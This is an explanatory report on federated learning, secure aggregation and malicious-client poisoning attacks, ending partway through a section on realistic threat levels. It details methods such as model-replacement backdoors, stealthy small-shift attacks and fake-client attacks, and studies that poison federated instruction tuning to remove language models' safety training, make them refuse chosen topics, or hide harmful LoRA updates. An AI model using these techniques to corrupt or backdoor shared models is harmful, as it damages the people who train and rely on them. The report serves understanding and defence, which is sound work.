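# Malicious-Client Attacks on Federated Learning and Verifiable Functional Encryption as a Defence

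## What is federated learning, and why are clients' contributions encrypted?

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. A central server sends the current model to the participants, known as clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the result, and the server combines the results into a new shared model. A client can be a phone or a hospital. *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), allows for "devices or entities".

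This arrangement creates two risks. The server may try to infer private data from what the clients send, and a client may send something that corrupts the shared model, an attack called poisoning. Encrypting the contributions reduces the first risk but makes poisoning harder to catch, because the server can no longer inspect each contribution. Verifiable functional encryption is a proposed solution. It lets the server decrypt only a weighted sum of the contributions, and each client proves that its encrypted contribution obeys stated rules. *VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) builds a full federated learning scheme on this idea.

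### One round of training

In this report, a model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. The standard method for training across many clients is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and also coined the term "federated learning".

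At the start of round $t$ the server holds a global model $w_t$. It picks a random set of clients and sends each of them a copy. Client $k$, which has $n_k$ training examples, splits them into small batches. For each batch it computes the gradient, a list showing how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then shifts the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After one or more passes through its data the client has a local model, $w_{t+1}^k$, which it sends to the server. The server averages the local models, giving more influence to clients with more data:

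$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples, and the fraction $n_k/n$ is the client's aggregation weight.

Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, so their aggregation weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. One parameter has a global value of 2.0, and local training changes it to 3.0, 2.4 and 1.8 on the three clients. The new global value is the weighted average, 0.1 × 3.0 + 0.3 × 2.4 + 0.6 × 1.8 = 2.10. The clients could instead send their updates, which are the differences from the old global value (+1.0, +0.4 and −0.2). The weighted average of these is +0.10, which also gives a new global value of 2.10. A real system does this for every parameter, often millions of them.

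McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition models gave a better model than either one if both had started from the same parameters, but a poor one if they had started from different random parameters. In FedAvg, all clients start each round from the same global model. Letting clients train for longer between rounds also cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending a gradient after every step, which matters when the clients are phones on slow connections.

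The formula includes no check on $w_{t+1}^k$ or $n_k$. McMahan and colleagues mentioned corrupted updates from clients as a practical problem but did not study it.

### Phones and hospitals

Federated learning across very many small devices, usually phones, is called "cross-device". A phone typically takes part only when it is charging and on free wi-fi, and it may drop out halfway through a round. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists Google, Apple and Meta among the companies with production systems, and describes systems that reach millions of devices. The best documented case is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. By February 2024, Google had trained more than 30 Gboard language models this way, for over 15 countries, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). Google combines federated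 learning with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no one person's data can change the result much. A later Google Research post, *Synthetic and federated*, describes the same combination for the small models behind Gboard's word prediction and correction.

"Cross-silo" systems link a few institutions that know one another. The Cancer AI Alliance, a group of four American cancer centres supported by companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, launched such a platform in October 2025, according to Dana-Farber, one of the four. By March 2026 the alliance was testing it in eight projects with de-identified clinical data, Fred Hutch (2026) reported. The US National Cancer Institute runs a separate network and in 2026 is funding four centres to combine small add-on sets of parameters that each centre trains locally, according to NCI's *federated learning*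 (2026).

Whether clients are institutions (cross-silo) or personal devices such as phones affects both who is likely to attack and which cryptography is practical. A hospital has a name, a contract and a reputation to lose, and its computers can stay online for a whole round. The server has much less information about a phone, and one person may control many phones. Schemes that rely on heavy cryptography therefore tend to be designed for the cross-silo setting. *TAPFed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) is one example, and it divides the server's job among several machines.

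### Who may misbehave

A security claim needs to specify the attacker it covers. Most work in this area assumes a fairly weak attacker, an honest-but-curious server that follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn private data from whatever it receives. A server that actively cheats could, for instance, alter the model it sends out so that the clients' replies reveal more, and defences against an honest-but-curious server do not necessarily prevent this.

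In the threat model of Cai and colleagues, clients may be malicious. A malicious client may submit random or carefully chosen parameters to damage the global model. It may also submit a malformed ciphertext (an encrypted message) or a false piece of the decryption key, so that decryption fails for everybody. Malicious clients may collude by pooling what they know to uncover an honest client's secrets.

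Cai and colleagues require at least two honest clients, as any scheme that reveals a sum must. If clients 1 and 2 in the example above share their updates with the server, it can subtract both from the total to calculate client 3's update. With two honest clients left, subtraction gives the server only the sum of their updates.

### What an update can reveal

Clients encrypt their updates because an update is computed from the client's data and sometimes reveals them quite directly, even though the data never leave the client. McMahan and colleagues described an early example of this, in which the nonzero entries of the gradient in a simple text model with one input per word show exactly which words the user has typed.

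For images the attack takes more work and goes by the name of gradient inversion. The server knows the global model, and if a client took only one training step, the server can also recover the client's gradient, since the update is just the gradient multiplied by a known step size. The server then looks for an input $x$ that would have produced the same gradient as the client's real data $x^*$:

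$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; d\big(\nabla L(x, y),\ \nabla L(x^*, y^*)\big)$$

In this formula, $L$ is the loss, $y$ and $y^*$ are the labels for the inputs, and $d$ measures the distance between two gradients. The attacker starts with an image of random noise, computes the gradient it would give, compares that with the client's gradient, and changes the pixels to bring the two closer. After thousands of repetitions, the noise may come to resemble the client's image.

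Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the attack in 2019. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, according to *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but the networks were shallow. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on modern models under conditions that favour the attacker. The client trained on a single image, and the attacker knew its label. Of five image classifiers tested at normal resolution, only Swin-T allowed a partly recognisable reconstruction. With two images in the batch, the reconstruction from Swin-T was noise. Three object detectors also resisted the attack when the clients trained in the usual way.

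Even small design choices affected whether a network leaked recognisable images. Two versions of ResNet-18, an older network, had the same depth and capacity but a different order of operations inside each block, and only one of them leaked such images.

These results are reassuring for large image models, but they have some important gaps. Valadi and colleagues tried only one target image per setting, and they left out attackers who already have good statistical knowledge of the client's data, who can do considerably better. They also warn that common medical-imaging set-ups, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the configurations that leaked. They did not study text or tabular data. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) cites other work that extends the attack to large batches, to leakage that builds up over several rounds,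 and to language models.

So the danger depends heavily on the model and the data, and an organisation may find it hard to tell in advance whether its contributions would expose personal information. This uncertainty has had practical consequences. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy authority concluded in 2023 that the local models might expose personal information through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended. Organisations can avoid much of this uncertainty if the server never sees an individual contribution.

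### Secure aggregation

FedAvg needs only the weighted average, so the server doesn't need to see each client's contribution. Secure aggregation protocols give the server only the total. The best-known design, from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017), masks each contribution with random numbers that cancel when the server adds the contributions together.

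Each of the three clients from the earlier example multiplies its update by its number of examples, which gives 100 × 1.0 = 100, 300 × 0.4 = 120 and 600 × (−0.2) = −120. All arithmetic wraps around at 10,000, like hours on a clock. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 4,170 for clients 1 and 2, 8,620 for clients 1 and 3, and 6,503 for clients 2 and 3. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask to its multiplied update, and the other subtracts the mask from its own.

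| Client | Number to hide | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | + 4,170 + 8,620 | 2,890 |
| 2 | 120 | − 4,170 + 6,503 | 2,453 |
| 3 | −120 | − 8,620 − 6,503 | 4,757 |

The three numbers sent add up to 10,100, which wraps around to 100. Dividing by the 1,000 examples gives 0.10, the same average update as before. The server can't learn anything from 2,890 alone, because with other masks it could stand for any value. Real systems first round the parameters to whole numbers and use a much larger range. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), for example, uses a range that wraps around at $2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion.

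Most of the protocol's complexity comes from handling clients that drop out. If client 3 loses its connection before sending, the server receives 2,890 + 2,453 = 5,343, while the true sum for clients 1 and 2 is 220, because the total still includes the masks they shared with client 3. Bonawitz and colleagues prepare for this by having every client split its secret key into shares and give one to each of the others. Any group of clients above a set threshold can rebuild a missing client's key, which lets the server compute the leftover masks and remove them.

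That repair creates a new weakness. If client 3 was only slow, and its number arrives after the server has rebuilt its masks, the server can remove them and read the contribution. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask and splits the secret behind that one too. The other clients will help the server remove either a client's shared masks or its private mask, but not both.

With about a thousand clients and a million parameters, the protocol requires each client to send only 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. But dropouts greatly increase the server's computing time. In a test with 500 clients and 100,000 parameters, it rose from 2 seconds with no dropouts to 143 seconds when 30% of clients dropped out. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding masks after dropouts as a major bottleneck for large systems.

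Gascón and Raykova (2026) report in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that Google has since deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but that its use has been limited because devices must stay online through several rounds of messages. Their newer protocol needs only one message from each device and runs inside protected hardware. Google is using it for statistics about how on-device AI performs, which is simpler than training a model.

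Secure aggregation reduces what the server learns about each client, but even a perfect protocol reveals the sum of the clients' contributions to the server in every round. Xu and colleagues point out that a curious server can use a series of combined models, together with the aggregation weights, to separate out individual contributions.

Its more serious weakness, in a system with malicious clients, is that it also hides which client sent a false update. Suppose client 1 enters 1,100 instead of 100. It then sends 3,890 instead of 2,890, and both look equally random. The total becomes 1,100, the average update becomes 1.10, and the global parameter moves from 2.0 to 3.10 instead of 2.10. The server may notice that something is wrong, but it cannot tell which client caused it. *SAFELearning* (2021) observes that hiding the local models lets an attacker submit any erroneous parameters.

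Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged this limit. Their server can spot an obviously broken total and start again with different clients, but smaller distortions, such as when a client sends "double its real values", are much harder to detect.

### Checking a number without seeing it

To solve this problem, a client has to convince the server that a hidden number follows the rules. The cryptography for this relies on a few ideas that recur throughout the later sections.

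One is a group in which discrete logarithms are hard. A group is a set of elements that can be multiplied together without leaving the set. For example, the powers of 2, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1, and then they repeat. It is easy to calculate that $2^6$ gives 18. Finding which power of 2 gives 18 is the discrete logarithm problem. With eleven elements, anyone can solve it by looking down the list. In the groups that cryptographers use, the number of elements has dozens of digits or more, and nobody knows a practical method for ordinary computers.

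Such a group lets a server add two exponents without knowing either, because multiplying $g^a$ by $g^b$ gives $g^{a+b}$. It also lets two clients in secure aggregation agree on a secret mask by exchanging public values. Client 1 picks a secret $a$ and publishes $g^a$, and client 2 picks a secret $b$ and publishes $g^b$. Each raises the other's published value to the power of its own secret. Both get $g^{ab}$, from which they generate the mask. An onlooker who has seen only $g^a$ and $g^b$ cannot feasibly compute $g^{ab}$.

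However, publishing $g^x$ alone may not hide a model parameter $x$. If $x$ can take only a few thousand values, an attacker can try them all. A commitment solves this by adding randomness. The client publishes $g^x h^r$, where $r$ is a large random number and $h$ is a second group element whose discrete logarithm with respect to $g$ nobody knows. This hides $x$, because for every possible $x$ some $r$ would give the same commitment. It also binds the client to $x$, because a client who could find a different value and random number that give the same commitment could compute the unknown logarithm. Cai and colleagues use this kind of commitment to tie each client to the pair of secret numbers that make up its encryption key.

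A zero-knowledge proof, finally, convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A classic example, due to the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, lets a client prove that it knows the secret $a$ behind a public value $A = g^a$:

1. The client picks a random number $r$ and sends $R = g^r$.
2. The server replies with a random challenge $c$.
3. The client sends $z = r + c \cdot a$.
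4. The server checks that $g^z = R \cdot A^c$.

In the toy group, where exponents wrap around at 11, let $a = 6$, so that $A = 18$. The client picks $r = 4$ and sends $R = 16$. If the challenge is 2, the client answers $4 + 2 \times 6 = 16$, which wraps around to 5. The server computes $2^5$ and $16 \times 18^2$, gets 9 for both, and accepts.

An honest client always passes this check, a property called completeness. A client that does not know $a$ can prepare for only one challenge, so in a large group its chance of passing is negligible. This property is called soundness. The server learns nothing about $a$, because the random $r$ hides it. The server could even have produced an equally convincing exchange by itself, by choosing $c$ and $z$ first and then computing an $R$ to match. In practice, the client usually derives the challenge from a hash, or scrambled digest, of its opening message,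 so the proof fits in one message and anyone can check it later.

The same technique can also prove more complex statements, such as that the number inside a commitment lies within a certain range. If every contribution had needed such a proof and the rules allowed at most 200, client 1 could not have got 1,100 accepted. Bonawitz and colleagues suggested this remedy in 2017 but left it to future work, because with the best techniques they knew of, a single such proof would have required more resources than their entire protocol.

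## How can a malicious client corrupt the shared model?

In the earlier example, client 1 entered 1,100 instead of 100, which is about as crude as an attack can be. Researchers have designed much subtler attacks, which differ in the attacker's goal and in how its clients pursue it.

*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) divides attacks first by aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on every kind of input until the model is unusable. A targeted attack causes errors only on inputs that the attacker has chosen, such as making the model classify pictures of aeroplanes as birds. A backdoor is a targeted attack that causes errors only when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger, such as a patch of bright pixels in one corner. Untargeted attacks do more damage, but the collapse in accuracy shows up if the server tests each new global model.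 A backdoor is harder to detect this way because it can leave accuracy on ordinary test inputs almost unchanged.

Attacks can also be divided by method. In data poisoning, the attacker changes a client's training data and lets the client train as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker can send any numbers it likes as the client's contribution, which makes this method more powerful. But data poisoning takes little skill, and it is hard to detect with a defence that only checks the computation, because the client performs every step of the training correctly.

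Attackers also differ in what they know. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr distinguish them by whether they can see the honest clients' updates and whether they know the server's aggregation rule. An attacker who controls only a few clients normally can't see what the others send, so experiments that give the attacker those updates show the worst case.

### False labels and random models

Label flipping is the standard form of data poisoning. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes an attack in which each malicious client picks a source class and a target class, then relabels all its examples of the first as the second, for instance labelling every aeroplane as a bird. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model's structure, the loss function or anybody else's data. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) reports an experiment on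 an undefended system using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. When 4% of the clients flipped labels, recall for the victim class (the share of its images that the model recognises) dropped by 10%.

An untargeted version flips every label. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019), malicious clients reverse the order of the classes, so in a set of handwritten digits every 0 becomes a 9 and every 1 becomes an 8.

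They also tested the Gaussian attack, in which the malicious clients send random models. For each parameter, the attacker estimates the mean and spread of the clients' local models and draws a random number from a bell curve with that mean and spread. On handwritten digits, this raised the error rate by at most one percentage point under each of three robust aggregation rules. The Gaussian attack is a fairly easy test for a defence because the random values centre on the honest mean, so they look much like honest contributions and their errors tend to cancel.

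Simple attacks can still do harm on harder tasks. When the clients trained a model on tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer, the Gaussian attack raised the error rate from 17% to 25% under one of the rules, and label flipping raised it to 37%.

### Scaling up to replace the model

Averaging gives each of ten clients only a tenth of the influence, and honest training soon overwrites whatever a malicious client has added. An attacker can overcome this by scaling up its contribution. Suppose the server averages ten clients equally, nine honest ones each send 5.1 for some parameter, and the attacker wants the average to be 0. The nine values add up to 45.9, so the attacker sends −45.9.

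The attacker seems to need the other clients' values for this, but Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found a way to do without them. Late in training the honest updates are small and partly cancel, so the attacker can treat their sum as zero. If $G$ is the current global model and $X$ is the model the attacker wants, its client sends

$$\tilde{L} = \gamma\,(X - G) + G$$

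In the example, $\gamma$ is 10, the number of clients. If the current global value is 5.0, the malicious client sends 10 × (0 − 5.0) + 5.0 = −45. The average is then 0.09, which is close enough to the target of 0 for most purposes. In general, $\gamma$ also depends on a server setting that controls how far the global model moves in each round. An attacker who doesn't know the right value can raise $\gamma$ a little every round and watch how the global model changes.

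Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement and used it to plant backdoors. The attacker first trains a model $X$ that does its normal job well but also has the hidden behaviour. In one experiment, 100 clients trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ten clients taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a striped wall. Nobody has to edit a photograph to trigger this kind of backdoor, because the feature is already part of the scene.

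The server selected the malicious client only once. Its scaled contribution immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, and the rate then fell gradually over later rounds. Accuracy on the normal task did not fall. A single round of training on the same mislabelled cars without scaling did not plant the backdoor.

Model replacement had an even larger advantage over data poisoning in a word-prediction model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained on posts by 83,293 Reddit users. The attacker wanted the model to complete a certain sentence with a chosen word, such as a brand name. With model replacement, an attacker who controlled 0.01% of the users, about eight people, achieved an average success rate of 50%. Data poisoning alone required control of 2.5% of the users.

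A server that can read individual contributions should easily spot one that is 100 times too large. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore added a second term to the attacker's training loss, which penalises anything the server's detector would flag as abnormal. If the server only limits the size of contributions, the attacker can scale up to that limit. They also point out that the attacker does not need to disguise its contribution under secure aggregation.

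More recent work has moved away from single-round attacks. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practice than malicious clients submitting backdoored updates over many rounds. If only one client does so, the backdoor may fade as the model continues to learn from honest clients.

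### Small shifts that look honest

Scaling makes a contribution stand out, which is what robust aggregation rules are designed to detect. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) instead describes an attack that keeps malicious contributions close to honest ones. Honest clients' contributions always differ somewhat because the clients train on different examples. If the malicious clients all send the same value, just inside this normal range, the server has little reason to reject it. They do this for every parameter at once, and the small errors add up to a bad model.

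Suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious and all send the same value for a parameter, and the server takes the median (the middle value) of each parameter. If two honest clients send values further from the mean in the same direction, 26 of the 50 values lie at or beyond the attackers' value, which makes it the median. The attackers therefore choose the largest shift from the mean that two honest clients are still likely to exceed.

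Baruch and colleagues put this limit at 1.75 standard deviations from the mean. Their calculation treats the two clients as a share of all 50, although only the 26 honest ones can fall that far from the mean by chance. Treating them as a share of those 26 gives a limit of about 1.4. In their experiments, they shifted the parameters by at most 1.5 standard deviations to leave room for error.

The attacker first trains its own clients honestly and estimates the mean and standard deviation from their results, so it doesn't need to see the honest clients' data. This works best if all clients have similar data, as Baruch and colleagues assume. The assumption fits a company that splits one dataset among its own machines better than it fits phones or hospitals.

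One test of the attack used CIFAR-10 with 51 clients, about a fifth of them malicious, and a shift of one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model's accuracy was 59.6%. Under Krum, a rule that adopts the one local model closest to its neighbours, accuracy fell by 66%, to about 20%. Under the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, it fell by 45%, to about 33%.

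A plain average did better than any of the defences, with a fall of 28%. If a fifth of the clients shift their values by one standard deviation, the average moves by only a fifth of a standard deviation, whereas Krum can adopt a malicious model whole. Averaging still isn't safe, because one scaled-up contribution can ruin the result. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who is unsure which aggregation rule is in use could assign one client to scaling and the rest to small shifts.

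The method can also plant backdoors. When 24% of clients were malicious and the server combined updates using the trimmed mean, a digit classifier labelled every test image with a bright square in the corner as a 0. Its accuracy on normal digits fell only from 96.1% to 95.3%.

### Attacks built for a particular rule

Baruch and colleagues used the same numbers against every defence. An attacker who knows the server's rule can do better by treating the attack as an optimisation problem. Fang and colleagues were the first to do this systematically. In each round the attacker works out whether each parameter would rise or fall without an attack, and records this as +1 or −1 in a list $s$. It then picks the malicious local models that push the result as far as possible in the opposite direction:

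$$\max\; s^{\top}(w - w')$$

Here $w$ is the global model that the server would have computed without the attack, and $w'$ is the one it computes with it.

Malicious clients can bias a trimmed mean even if the server discards every value they send. Suppose a parameter is currently 5.0 and eight honest clients send 5.1, 5.2 and so on up to 5.8. Two malicious clients each send 5.0, just below the lowest honest value. The server drops the two lowest and two highest values, which removes both malicious values but also the honest 5.7 and 5.8. The remaining values average 5.35. If the two malicious clients had trained honestly and sent 5.3 and 5.6, for example, the result would have been 5.45. The attack therefore slows the parameter's rise, and the malicious clients can do the same to every parameter in every round.

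Krum requires a different attack. One malicious client starts from the current global model and takes a step against the direction of $s$. The other malicious clients send near-copies of the resulting model, because Krum favours models with close neighbours. The attacker simulates Krum on its own computer, starting with a very large step and halving it until it selects the malicious model.

The attacker would ideally know all the honest local models for these calculations. If it doesn't, it can use the models its own clients would have sent without the attack as a sample of them. Fang and colleagues tested both versions with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, on a neural network for handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The table shows the share of test digits that the final model got wrong.

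| Aggregation rule | No attack | Gaussian | Label flipping | Optimised, own clients' data only | Optimised, everyone's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr improved on this two years later with a simpler method. The attacker averages the honest updates it knows, chooses a harmful direction, and searches for the largest step in that direction that still passes the server's rule. The damage depends heavily on the direction chosen. Against one rule on CIFAR-10, the most effective of three directions cut accuracy by 36.8 percentage points and the least effective by 14.2.

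They also designed attacks for an attacker who doesn't know the server's aggregation rule. Most rules reject updates that lie far from the others, so one of these attacks, Min-Max, pushes the malicious update as far as it can while keeping it no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

In a test with 50 clients, ten of them malicious, a CIFAR-10 model trained with the trimmed mean was 67.7% accurate without an attack. An attacker who knew both the aggregation rule and all the honest updates cut accuracy by 45.8 percentage points. An attacker who knew neither, and used Min-Max, still cut it by 38.7 points, twice as much as the method of Baruch and colleagues did with the same knowledge. Knowledge made a larger difference against Krum, where accuracy fell by 43.6 points with full knowledge and 30.2 without. Keeping the rule secret therefore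 gives the server some protection, but not enough to rely on. The weaker attacker in these tests still had genuine training data on its own clients.

### Fake clients

Taking over many genuine devices is expensive, so *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) considers an attacker who creates fake clients instead. Free software can simulate many Android phones on one computer, and the attacker fully controls all of them. The fake clients have no real data, and the attacker learns nothing about the system except the global model that the server sends out each round.

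That turns out to be enough. The attacker picks a useless base model $w'$, for example one with random parameters. In every round $t$, each fake client sends

$$g_t = \lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

which is the difference between the useless model and the current global model, multiplied by a large number $\lambda$ (a million, in most of the tests). Every fake client thus drags the global model towards the same bad destination.

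Cao and Gong added 100 fake clients to 1,000 genuine ones that were training a model on customers' purchase records. The server used the trimmed mean and knew how many clients were fake. MPAF lowered the model's accuracy by 32%, while fake clients that sent large random numbers, or that tried to reverse the model's last step, lowered it by at most 4%. When the server took a plain average instead, ten fake clients using any of these methods were enough to reduce the model to guessing. Large random numbers, unlike the realistic random models of the Gaussian attack, can therefore ruin an undefended model, but a simple rule like the trimmed mean prevents most of the damage.

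*Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places attacks like MPAF at one end of a spectrum of difficulty and impact, because they require the least knowledge and ability from the attacker. Attacks that use compromised genuine clients are harder to carry out, but give the attacker real data.

### Pushing in one direction for many rounds

Robust aggregation rules weaken each round of an attack but don't always remove it. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found that what remains does little lasting harm because the malicious updates often change direction between rounds, and much of the damage from one round cancels the damage from the round before. With MPAF, more than 35% of the parameters switched between an upward and a downward push each round. With the attack of Fang and colleagues, the figure was above 40% for most of the training.

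The PoisonedFL attack, presented at the CVPR conference in 2025, avoids this. At the start, the attacker randomly chooses whether to push each parameter up or down, and all the fake clients keep to those choices until training ends. Random directions work because almost any large random change ruins a model.

The attacker varies only the size of its push on the model. It roughly estimates what honest updates look like by comparing the last two global models and subtracting its own estimated share of the change. It then gives its updates similar proportions to make them harder to filter out.

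The attacker can also find out whether the defence is working. It counts how many of the global model's parameters have moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. If the server has filtered out the fake updates, about half of the parameters should match that direction by chance. If clearly more than half match, the attack is getting through and the attacker continues. Otherwise it reduces the size of its updates by 30% and tries again. All of this requires only the global model, which clients receive in any ordinary federated system, even one that encrypts their contributions.

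Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL with 1,200 genuine and 240 fake clients, with a tenth of them taking part in each round. The table shows the error rates on handwritten digits, where guessing would give about 90%. Multi-Krum averages several local models that lie close together, and the norm bound limits the size of each update. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from its own small, clean dataset.

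| Defence | No attack | Fang and colleagues | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 6.0% | 2.8% | 75.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| Norm bound | 2.3% | 5.5% | 31.0% | 90.3% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 88.7% |

The older attack did poorly here even though Xie and colleagues gave it access to every genuine client's local model. PoisonedFL was weaker in some settings. On the purchase records, the FLAME defence held the error rate to 28%, compared with 12% without an attack. With 5% fake clients instead of 20%, Multi-Krum and FLAME resisted it on CIFAR-10, but the other defences failed.

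Xie and colleagues tested a countermeasure that looks for clients whose updates always point the same way. It reliably caught the fake clients, but when the attacker reversed a little over 8% of the directions at random in each round, it caught no fake clients and the attack still succeeded. They acknowledge that these attacks are harder in cross-silo systems, which often verify their clients before training starts.

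Some attackers try to make the model only slightly worse, since this is less likely to raise suspicion than making it stop working. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) introduces a method that aims for an amount of damage the attacker sets in advance.

### Attacks on language models

Most of these experiments used small image classifiers. Since 2024, researchers have also studied attacks on federated instruction tuning, in which clients further train an existing language model on their own examples of requests and good answers.

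Such models have billions of parameters, so clients rarely train all of them. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, as the mainstream method. The original parameters stay fixed, and each client trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product is added to a large matrix in the model. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million parameters, but at typical sizes for A and B, the client trains and sends only about 65,000.

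Attackers often target the model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) was the first to show that malicious clients can undo this training. They replace their training data with examples of unsafe behaviour, which they can generate automatically, and then train as usual. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) found the same weakness in a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. When 20% of the clients were malicious, the global model became markedly less safe and produced more harmful content, and larger shares of malicious clients made this worse. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another developer, showed a similar pattern.

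The two studies reached different conclusions about whether the server can identify malicious clients. The 2024 study concluded that malicious and benign clients are hard to distinguish by their models, and proposed repairing the shared model after training by having the server generate safe examples and fine-tune the model on them. *Safe-FedLLM* found that malicious and benign updates formed separable patterns in the LoRA matrices, and it filters out suspicious clients before aggregation. Whether the clients can be distinguished may well depend on the data and the attack. Only the repair is straightforward to combine with encryption, because it needs only the final model, while the filter has to examine each client's matrices.

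Malicious clients can also exploit safety training. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), they taught a shared model to refuse requests about a topic the attacker chose. Each client had 500 training examples, 3% of them safety examples, which was enough for a high safety score of 95 without an attack. Refusals on the chosen topic became more frequent as the share of malicious clients grew. At 20%, the model's general helpfulness and safety also began to decline, partly because there were fewer unpoisoned examples.

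LoRA gives malicious clients another way to corrupt the model. Clients send the matrices A and B separately, but only their product changes the model, and in common systems the server never checks the product. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*. In tests on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2, they used matrices that each looked normal but combined into a harmful update. Standard anomaly detectors did not detect the attack, and a rule that checked A and B one at a time could miss it in the same way.

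## How much harm do these attacks do under realistic conditions?

Many of the experiments above gave the attacker control of about a fifth of the clients. Researchers disagree about how much can be learned about real systems from such tests, since a fifth of the clients can be two hospitals in one system and many millions of phones in another.

### The argument that the threat is small

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that earlier research had greatly overstated the danger to production systems. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs some of the largest such systems. The team studied only untargeted attacks, and compared the settings of earlier experiments with those they considered realistic.

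| Setting | Earlier experiments | Realistic for phones |
|---|---|---|
| Total clients | 50–100 | 1,000 to 10 billion |
| Clients picked per round | All | A small fraction |
| Malicious clients, data poisoning | 20–50% | Up to 0.1% |
| Malicious clients, model poisoning | 20–50% | Up to 0.01% |

The realistic figures come from surveys of production systems and discussions among specialists, so they are expert judgements rather than measurements.

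The main argument for such low figures is cost. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so 25% of its clients would be 250 million phones. An attacker who wants to send crafted updates must either buy phones at about $25 each and unlock their operating systems, or rent or build a network of hacked phones. The attacker must also evade anti-malware software and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone who controlled that many phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or through advertising fraud. Data poisoning is cheaper because the attacker doesn't need to break into the phone's software, which is why its limit is ten times higher.

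The most informative of the paper's three datasets is FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters split among 34,000 simulated clients, because in the standard set-ups for the other two, 0.01% of clients is less than one client. The server picked 50 clients in each of 500 rounds and took a plain average of their updates. Without an attack, the model was about 83% accurate. The paper gives two different sets of losses. According to its introduction, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients reduced accuracy by 2 percentage points and model poisoning by 0.01% reduced it by 10. According to its results section, the losses were about 5 and 2 points respectively. Even the largest of these losses would leave the model usable, at about 73% accuracy.

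Random selection explains much of this. When 0.01% of clients are malicious, the server picks one only two or three times in 500 rounds. The measure of damage was also lenient, because it used the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training and so left out any later loss. That loss can be large, since a single contribution of unlimited size can destroy a plain average. A real server would keep the peak accuracy only if it noticed the collapse and went back to an earlier model.

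Cheap defences removed most of the remaining harm. One is norm bounding, which shrinks any update $\Delta$ whose overall size exceeds a limit $\tau$:

$$\Delta \;\rightarrow\; \Delta \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}\right)$$

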